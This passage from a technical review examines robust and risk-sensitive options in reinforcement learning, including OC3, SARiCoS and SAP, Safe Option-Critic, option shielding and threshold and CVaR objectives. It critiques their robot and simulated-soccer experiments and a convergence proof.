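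After average training, the hopper ran leaning far forward, which carried it over the block on normal ground but made it slip and fall when friction was low. The OC3 hopper kept its torso upright. On normal ground it hopped onto the block and slid across. On slippery ground it stopped in front of the block, which avoided a fall but left the task unfinished. A designer may or may not want that behavior.

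The half-cheetah experiment provides the best evidence that options themselves can contribute to robustness. OC3 learned one option for running and another for steadying the body, and used the steadying option mainly under rare conditions. The agent learned when to switch between them, whereas in RO-DQN the task determined when to switch. But every method in the main comparison used options, so the comparison does not show whether a single policy with the same CVaR limit would have done equally well.

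The worst-case method in these tests was also a version that Hiraoka and colleagues built themselves, because the original, RO-DQN, chooses among a few discrete actions, while these robots need continuous forces at their joints. They put a worst-case value into the learning error of a different algorithm and divided continuous quantities into a finite set of values so that it could search for the worst case. Its results are evidence against worst-case training in general more than against ROPI as Mankowitz and colleagues wrote it. The method still had the best worst-tenth result of the three rival methods in the discrete walker setting.

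Unlike worst-case training, the CVaR limit requires a probability for each model. Hiraoka and colleagues acknowledge that this distribution may be wrong and suggest updating it with data from the real environment. They also tested trained options on conditions spread evenly over a wider range than in training, and OC3 performed better than average training when the range was large. Still, a designer who knows that arms may be 1 to 2 m long but not how often each length occurs cannot calculate a meaningful CVaR. Worst-case training can still be used there, though it produces more cautious behavior.

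### What "robust" means in recent work

Robustness to uncertain dynamics has not become a major theme in research on options. Klissarov and colleagues give it no section in their 2025 overview, even though one of them, Doina Precup, also co-wrote *Learning Robust Options*. They organise the field by how options help with exploration, working out which decisions led to a result, transfer to new situations, and making an agent's behaviour understandable. They discuss changed conditions under transfer, where an option learned in one situation may remain useful in a similar one, and under non-stationarity, where the agent has to keep adapting.

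The wider field has continued to move from worst cases to averages. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) starts from the robust MDP but averages over the possible models. It calls worst-case analysis, which treats the environment as an adversary, "overly pessimistic" for that reason.

*Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (Ammoura, Kayal and Daher, 2026) has "robust" in its subtitle but uses no uncertainty set and no worst case. It addresses when an agent should abandon an option. Earlier methods apply a fixed penalty for stopping an option, because otherwise learned options tend to shrink to single actions. This paper instead bases the penalty on how much more valuable the current option is than the best alternative. If the environment changes and the current option loses its value, the penalty falls and the agent switches sooner.

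They tested this on a task in which a ball has to reach a goal among obstacles, and moved the goal after 250 episodes. In the next ten episodes, their agent succeeded 52% of the time on average, compared with 18% for an agent with a fixed penalty. Results varied widely across the ten training runs, with standard deviations of 27 and 38 percentage points respectively. When they changed the obstacles instead, their agent succeeded 100% of the time and the fixed-penalty agent 87%.

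These agents keep learning after the change, whereas RO-DQN must handle a new pole length with its existing policy. Quick recovery is useful when some failures are acceptable while the agent adjusts, as in a simulation. It would not help the factory robot of Mankowitz and colleagues if even one dropped box is too expensive.

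## Options with a learned risk parameter

Robust training prepares an agent for dynamics that the designer is unsure of. But even when the designer knows the dynamics exactly, outcomes can vary by chance, so the same shot from the same spot sometimes goes in and sometimes doesn't. How much risk a striker should accept depends on the score. Near the end of a match, a long shot makes more sense for a team that is a goal down, because it will lose anyway if it doesn't score, than for a team that is a goal up and doesn't need another.

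In their 2016 paper, Mankowitz and colleagues tried to build this into options. They trained for the chance of reaching a target and also gave each option a number that sets how boldly it acts. They call the resulting behaviour "situational awareness", a term from human-factors research. The term has a different meaning in *AI Awareness*, a review by Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), where it refers to a language model's grasp of the context in which it operates.

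### The chance of reaching a target

In 2011, Xu and Mannor, in *Probabilistic Goal Markov Decision Processes*, proposed maximising the probability that the total reward over T steps reaches a fixed target β:

maximise P(r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T ≥ β).

In one of their examples, a driver with a plane to catch cares more about arriving before the flight leaves than about the average travel time.

Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards step by step, but success here depends on whether the total reaches the target β. Xu and Mannor therefore change the process in two ways. They add the reward collected so far, w, to the state, so that a step with reward r leads from (x, w) to (x′, w + r). They also replace the original rewards with a single reward at the last step, which is 1 if w ≥ β and 0 otherwise. The expected value of this reward is the probability of success, so an agent that maximises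 expected reward in the new process also maximises its chance of reaching the target in the original one.

Suppose the target is 1 and the agent has two possible plays. The safe play always adds 0.8. The risky play adds 3 with probability 0.3 and otherwise loses 1. If the agent chooses well afterwards, its chances of success are:

| Total so far | Plays left | Safe play now | Risky play now |
|---|---|---|---|
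| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.51 |

The risky play averages only 0.2, so an agent that maximised average reward would always play safe. The threshold agent gambles in the first row because the safe play cannot reach the target. The first and third rows have the same total but different best plays, so the agent also needs to know how much time is left. Xu and Mannor prove that an optimal policy may need to know the state, the time and the total so far, but needs nothing else about the past.

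The objective does not depend on how far a miss falls short. If the risky play lost 100 instead of 1, the agent in the first row would still choose it. CVaR, which Hiraoka and colleagues used to limit the losses of robust options, depends on the size of a bad outcome and would favour the safe play in all three rows.

With whole-number rewards of size at most K, the total over T steps can take 2TK + 1 values, so for an episode of 150 steps with rewards of size up to 10, the new process needs about 3,000 times as many states as the old one. Xu and Mannor also prove that the problem is NP-hard, by turning the knapsack problem into it. In the knapsack problem, one has to pack items of sufficient total value without exceeding a weight limit. In their version, taking an item earns its value, but each unit of weight halves the agent's chance of avoiding a ruinous penalty. Items weighing 5 units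 in total leave a chance of 1 in 32, so a policy that reaches the required value with at least that probability picks items that weigh no more than 5 units.

### How SARiCoS learns

SARiCoS, the algorithm of the 2016 paper, avoids listing all these states by using policy gradients. Each option has an extra number y, its risk-awareness parameter. For the dribbling option, y is the power of the kick. The agent first chooses an option o and then draws y from a distribution that belongs to that option:

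μ(o, y | z) = μ_α(o | z) · μ_Ω(y | z, o),

where z is the state together with the reward so far, α holds the parameters of the inter-option policy, and Ω those of the distributions for y. Dribbling power follows a normal distribution with a fixed variance. Its mean is a weighted sum of the striker's coordinates, its distance from the goal and the reward so far, and the algorithm learns the weights.

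Suppose the mean is 80 in some state and the agent draws 95. If the episode reaches the target, the update moves the mean towards 95. If it fails, the reward is zero and the basic update changes nothing. The soccer experiment used an actor-critic version, in which a learned value estimate makes the updates less noisy.

SARiCoS updates α with step size aₖ and Ω with a larger step size bₖ, so that the options' parameters adapt quickly while the choice among options changes slowly. Theorem 2 in the paper states that α and Ω converge to a local optimum if the step sizes shrink in the usual way and bₖ > aₖ.

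That last condition is too weak for the proof. Arguments of this type need aₖ/bₖ to shrink to zero, so that the slow parameters stay almost constant while the fast ones adjust. The step sizes aₖ = 1/k and bₖ = 2/k satisfy the conditions of Theorem 2, but their ratio is always one half. *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) imposes a condition of the stronger kind on its policy updates. The proof of Theorem 2 also assumes that the slow process reaches a single equilibrium from any starting point, which is hard to reconcile with a theorem about a set of local optima.

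The step-size error probably matters little in practice. Both updates maximize the same objective, so keeping their step sizes in a fixed ratio is ordinary gradient ascent with some parameters rescaled. Under the usual conditions, that also leads to a local optimum at best.

### Winning and losing strikers

Mankowitz and colleagues tested SARiCoS with one striker against a goalkeeper, in three trials of 20,000 episodes. The striker had 150 steps and three options: moving to the ball, shooting and dribbling. It learned when to use each option and how hard to kick when dribbling, on a scale from 0 to 150.

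The ordinary rewards were hand-designed. The striker earned small amounts for moving to the ball, dribbling outside the penalty area and shooting from close range, and lost some for dribbling inside the area or shooting from far away. At every step it also received a positive reward if its team was winning and a negative one if not. The target for the total was 1 throughout. A comparison agent maximised the expected total of the ordinary rewards.

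| Per 100 test episodes | SARiCoS, losing 0–1 | Expected return, losing 0–1 | SARiCoS, winning 1–0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | 74.3 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Ran out of time | 1.0 | 47.0 | 90.3 |
| Average length in steps | 70.0 | 107.3 | 142.3 |
| Average ordinary reward | 6.3 | −0.3 | 3.9 |

The losing SARiCoS striker kicked hard near the halfway line and more softly near the goal, where a long touch would give the ball to the goalkeeper. Its average kick power was about 100, and the goalkeeper took the ball 21 times per 100 episodes. The winning striker dribbled slowly until it had passed the target, then stood on the ball. It lost the ball to the goalkeeper only 7.3 times per 100 episodes.

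Mankowitz and colleagues present this time-wasting as a human behaviour that emerges from the risk-sensitive objective, but the reward design may explain it just as well. While the team leads, the striker earns a reward at every step, and scoring a goal ends the episode and these rewards. An agent maximising expected return might also have learned to stand on the ball, but they report results for such an agent only in the losing situation. They also don't report how often SARiCoS reached its target, which is the quantity it was meant to maximise.

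Each situation seems to have had its own policy. In the 2017 revision, Mankowitz and colleagues say that both situations use the same options, but that the algorithm learns different parameters for each. The listed inputs include neither the score nor the time. Both situations start with a total of zero, so a single policy would begin with the same average dribbling power in each. Later in the episode, the total would indicate the score, because it falls at every step for a losing team. A single policy could therefore have learned to adapt, but the experiment provides no evidence that one did.

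### Did the threshold correct a bad reward?

Mankowitz and colleagues concluded in 2016 that risk-aware options overcome badly designed rewards. They report that the striker trained to maximize expected return settled for the small rewards for dribbling and moving to the ball. The SARiCoS striker could not reach its target with these rewards alone, so it had to try to score.

The ordinary rewards in the table suggest instead that the expected-return agent was stuck in a poor local optimum. It earned −0.3, while the agent that scored goals earned 6.3 under the same reward function. The expected-return agent also often failed to keep standing on the ball, since about half of its episodes ended before the time limit without a goal, presumably because it lost possession.

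A real test would use rewards that bad behaviour maximises. Suppose dribbling earned 0.02 per step, a goal earned 2, and nothing penalised a losing team. Dribbling for all 150 steps would earn 3, more than a quick goal. A threshold agent with a target of 1 could reach it in 50 steps of dribbling and would have no reason to shoot. Only a target above 3 would force it to score, and to set that target, the designer would have to know how much the small rewards can add up to. The threshold worked in the losing situation because the penalty for being behind kept the total below 1. In the winning situation, the striker passed the same target while scoring almost no goals.

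The threshold also simplified the learning signal. For a losing striker, reaching 1 nearly always meant scoring, so SARiCoS received a reward of roughly 1 for a goal and 0 for anything else. The experiment did not include an expected-return agent trained on that simpler reward, so it cannot separate the benefit of a risk-sensitive objective from the benefit of dropping the distracting rewards.

### From "risk" to "vigor"

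The 2017 revision, which dropped the claim about rewards, renames the algorithm SAP, for Situationally Aware Options. It also calls the learned number vigor, meaning the force or rate with which an option acts, and compares it to the effect of dopamine on human behaviour. Risk becomes one of several things such a parameter might control. This broader description is more accurate, since a hard kick in an empty midfield is vigorous but not especially risky.

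The revision adds a task in which the agent must get around a wall without falling into a pit above it. Wind pushes the agent east at random speeds. The agent receives a reward of 100 for reaching the goal, and penalties of 10 for falling into the pit and 1 for each step. ASAP supplied two fixed options like those in its two-room task. When the ASAP agent starts low down beside the wall, the wind carries it into the pit before it has climbed high enough.

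SAP kept these options and added a learned adjustment of between −0.05 and 0.05 to the strength of the eastward move. It learned to weaken the move on the near side of the wall and strengthen it on the far side. Over ten trials, the SAP agent reached the goal in an average of 132 of 1,000 test episodes, compared with 13 for the ASAP agent.

This is a tenfold improvement, but the SAP agent still failed in 87% of episodes. The comparison also changes both the objective and the policy. SAP's adjustment depends on the agent's coordinates and their squares, while the original options ignore the state, so the extra inputs could account for the whole gain. Testing an agent with the same adjustment and the ordinary objective would have shown whether they do.

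Mankowitz and colleagues also answer the objection that a better reward, or a clock in the state, would produce the same behaviour. Their reply about rewards is that there is no general way to write situational awareness into a reward function, and that expected return is known to be a poor model of attitudes to risk. The second point holds for expected return under the original rewards. But their own method works by converting the problem into one of maximising expected return, and it still relies on hand-designed rewards and a hand-picked target.

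Their reply about adding a clock to the state is weaker. They say this is computationally inefficient and that the Markov assumption may not hold. But a clock adds only one number, as does the accumulated reward they already include. It would also help make the process Markov, because the final reward depends on whether time has run out. The third row of the earlier example shows that the best play can depend on the time left even when the total is the same. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) cites later evidence that time-aware states make learned policies more stable. In soccer, the reward for the score arrives at every step, so the total may have served as a rough clock.

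### Later risk-sensitive options

Jain, Khetarpal and Precup (2018), in *Safe Option-Critic*, took a different approach to risk. They started from option-critic, a method that learns what options do and when they stop, and added a penalty for unpredictable outcomes:

maximise E[ Q(s₀, o₀) − ψ · E(δ²) ].

Q is the expected return from the first state and option, δ is the temporal-difference error, and ψ sets the strength of the penalty. One experiment used a grid of four rooms with a slippery patch of floor that gave random rewards between −15 and 15. These rewards averaged zero, the same as on normal floor, so an ordinary agent had no reason to avoid the patch. With ψ = 0.05, the agent went around it and its returns varied less.

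The penalty also raised scores in Atari games, from 2,285 to 2,711 in Ms. Pac-Man and from 761 to 925 in Amidar. But it needed careful tuning. In a third game, ψ = 0.05 raised the average score slightly, from 16,881 to 17,642, while ψ = 0.15 cut it to 1,478. Squaring the error penalises better-than-expected results as much as worse-than-expected ones, so this method would not teach a losing striker to take risks.

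Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, estimate the chance that an option will finish without breaking a safety rule. An option with ten steps, each safe with probability 0.99, has about a 90% chance of finishing safely. The agent multiplies its preference for each option by this chance, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If its preferences for two options are equal and their chances are 0.9 and 0.3, it chooses them with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25.

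They tested this in a simulated city with four ready-made options, each leading to the next intersection in one direction. In one version, the agent had to repeat its previous move with probability 0.3, so it could not always stop in time. Judging whole options led to 75% fewer violations than judging single actions, and 98% fewer when they trained the safety estimate in advance. Unlike SARiCoS, this method keeps safety separate from reward, so a designer does not have to combine them in one total, but it does need explicit safety rules.

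### The threshold among other risk measures

The threshold objective has reappeared outside research on options. Farhi (2025), in *R2L*, applies it to finding routes that are likely to meet a deadline. The paper presents the objective as a "novel formulation", but uses essentially the same extended state as Xu and Mannor did in 2011.

Xia and Pan (2025), in *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion*, connect the threshold objective to value at risk, a standard measure in finance. The threshold objective maximises the chance of reaching a fixed reward. With value at risk, the designer chooses a probability instead, such as 10%, and the aim is to maximise the reward that marks the boundary of the worst 10% of outcomes. Their algorithm finds the policy least likely to end at or below the current target. If that probability is under 10%, it raises the target and searches again.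 This method would suit a designer who can name an acceptable failure rate but has no basis for a target like the 1 in the soccer test. They prove that it finds the best policy when the model is finite and known. They also note that earlier policy-gradient methods for value at risk, which update at two speeds as SARiCoS does, suffer from local optima.

CVaR is one of the spectral risk measures, which are weighted averages of outcomes that never give a better outcome more weight than a worse one. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (Moghimi and Ku, 2025) uses other measures in this family because CVaR ignores everything outside the worst fraction of outcomes, a fault known as "blindness to success". With a CVaR objective for the whole episode, an agent becomes more cautious after good luck, much like the winning striker. But no agent using a spectral risk measure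 would choose the risky play in the earlier example, because the safe play has the higher average and no bad outcomes. Mankowitz and colleagues suggest that CVaR could replace the threshold in their method. That would suit a team protecting a lead, but a losing team would no longer have a reason to gamble.

Adding the reward so far to the state remains common. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) uses a version of it for CVaR. However, *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) points out that adding this reward to the state makes the learning signal sparse, as in SARiCoS, where the signal comes only at the end of an episode. The agent also has to keep track of its rewards after training, as the title of *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026)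 states. A SARiCoS striker in a real match would need to count its small rewards for dribbling, or use a learned model to estimate them.
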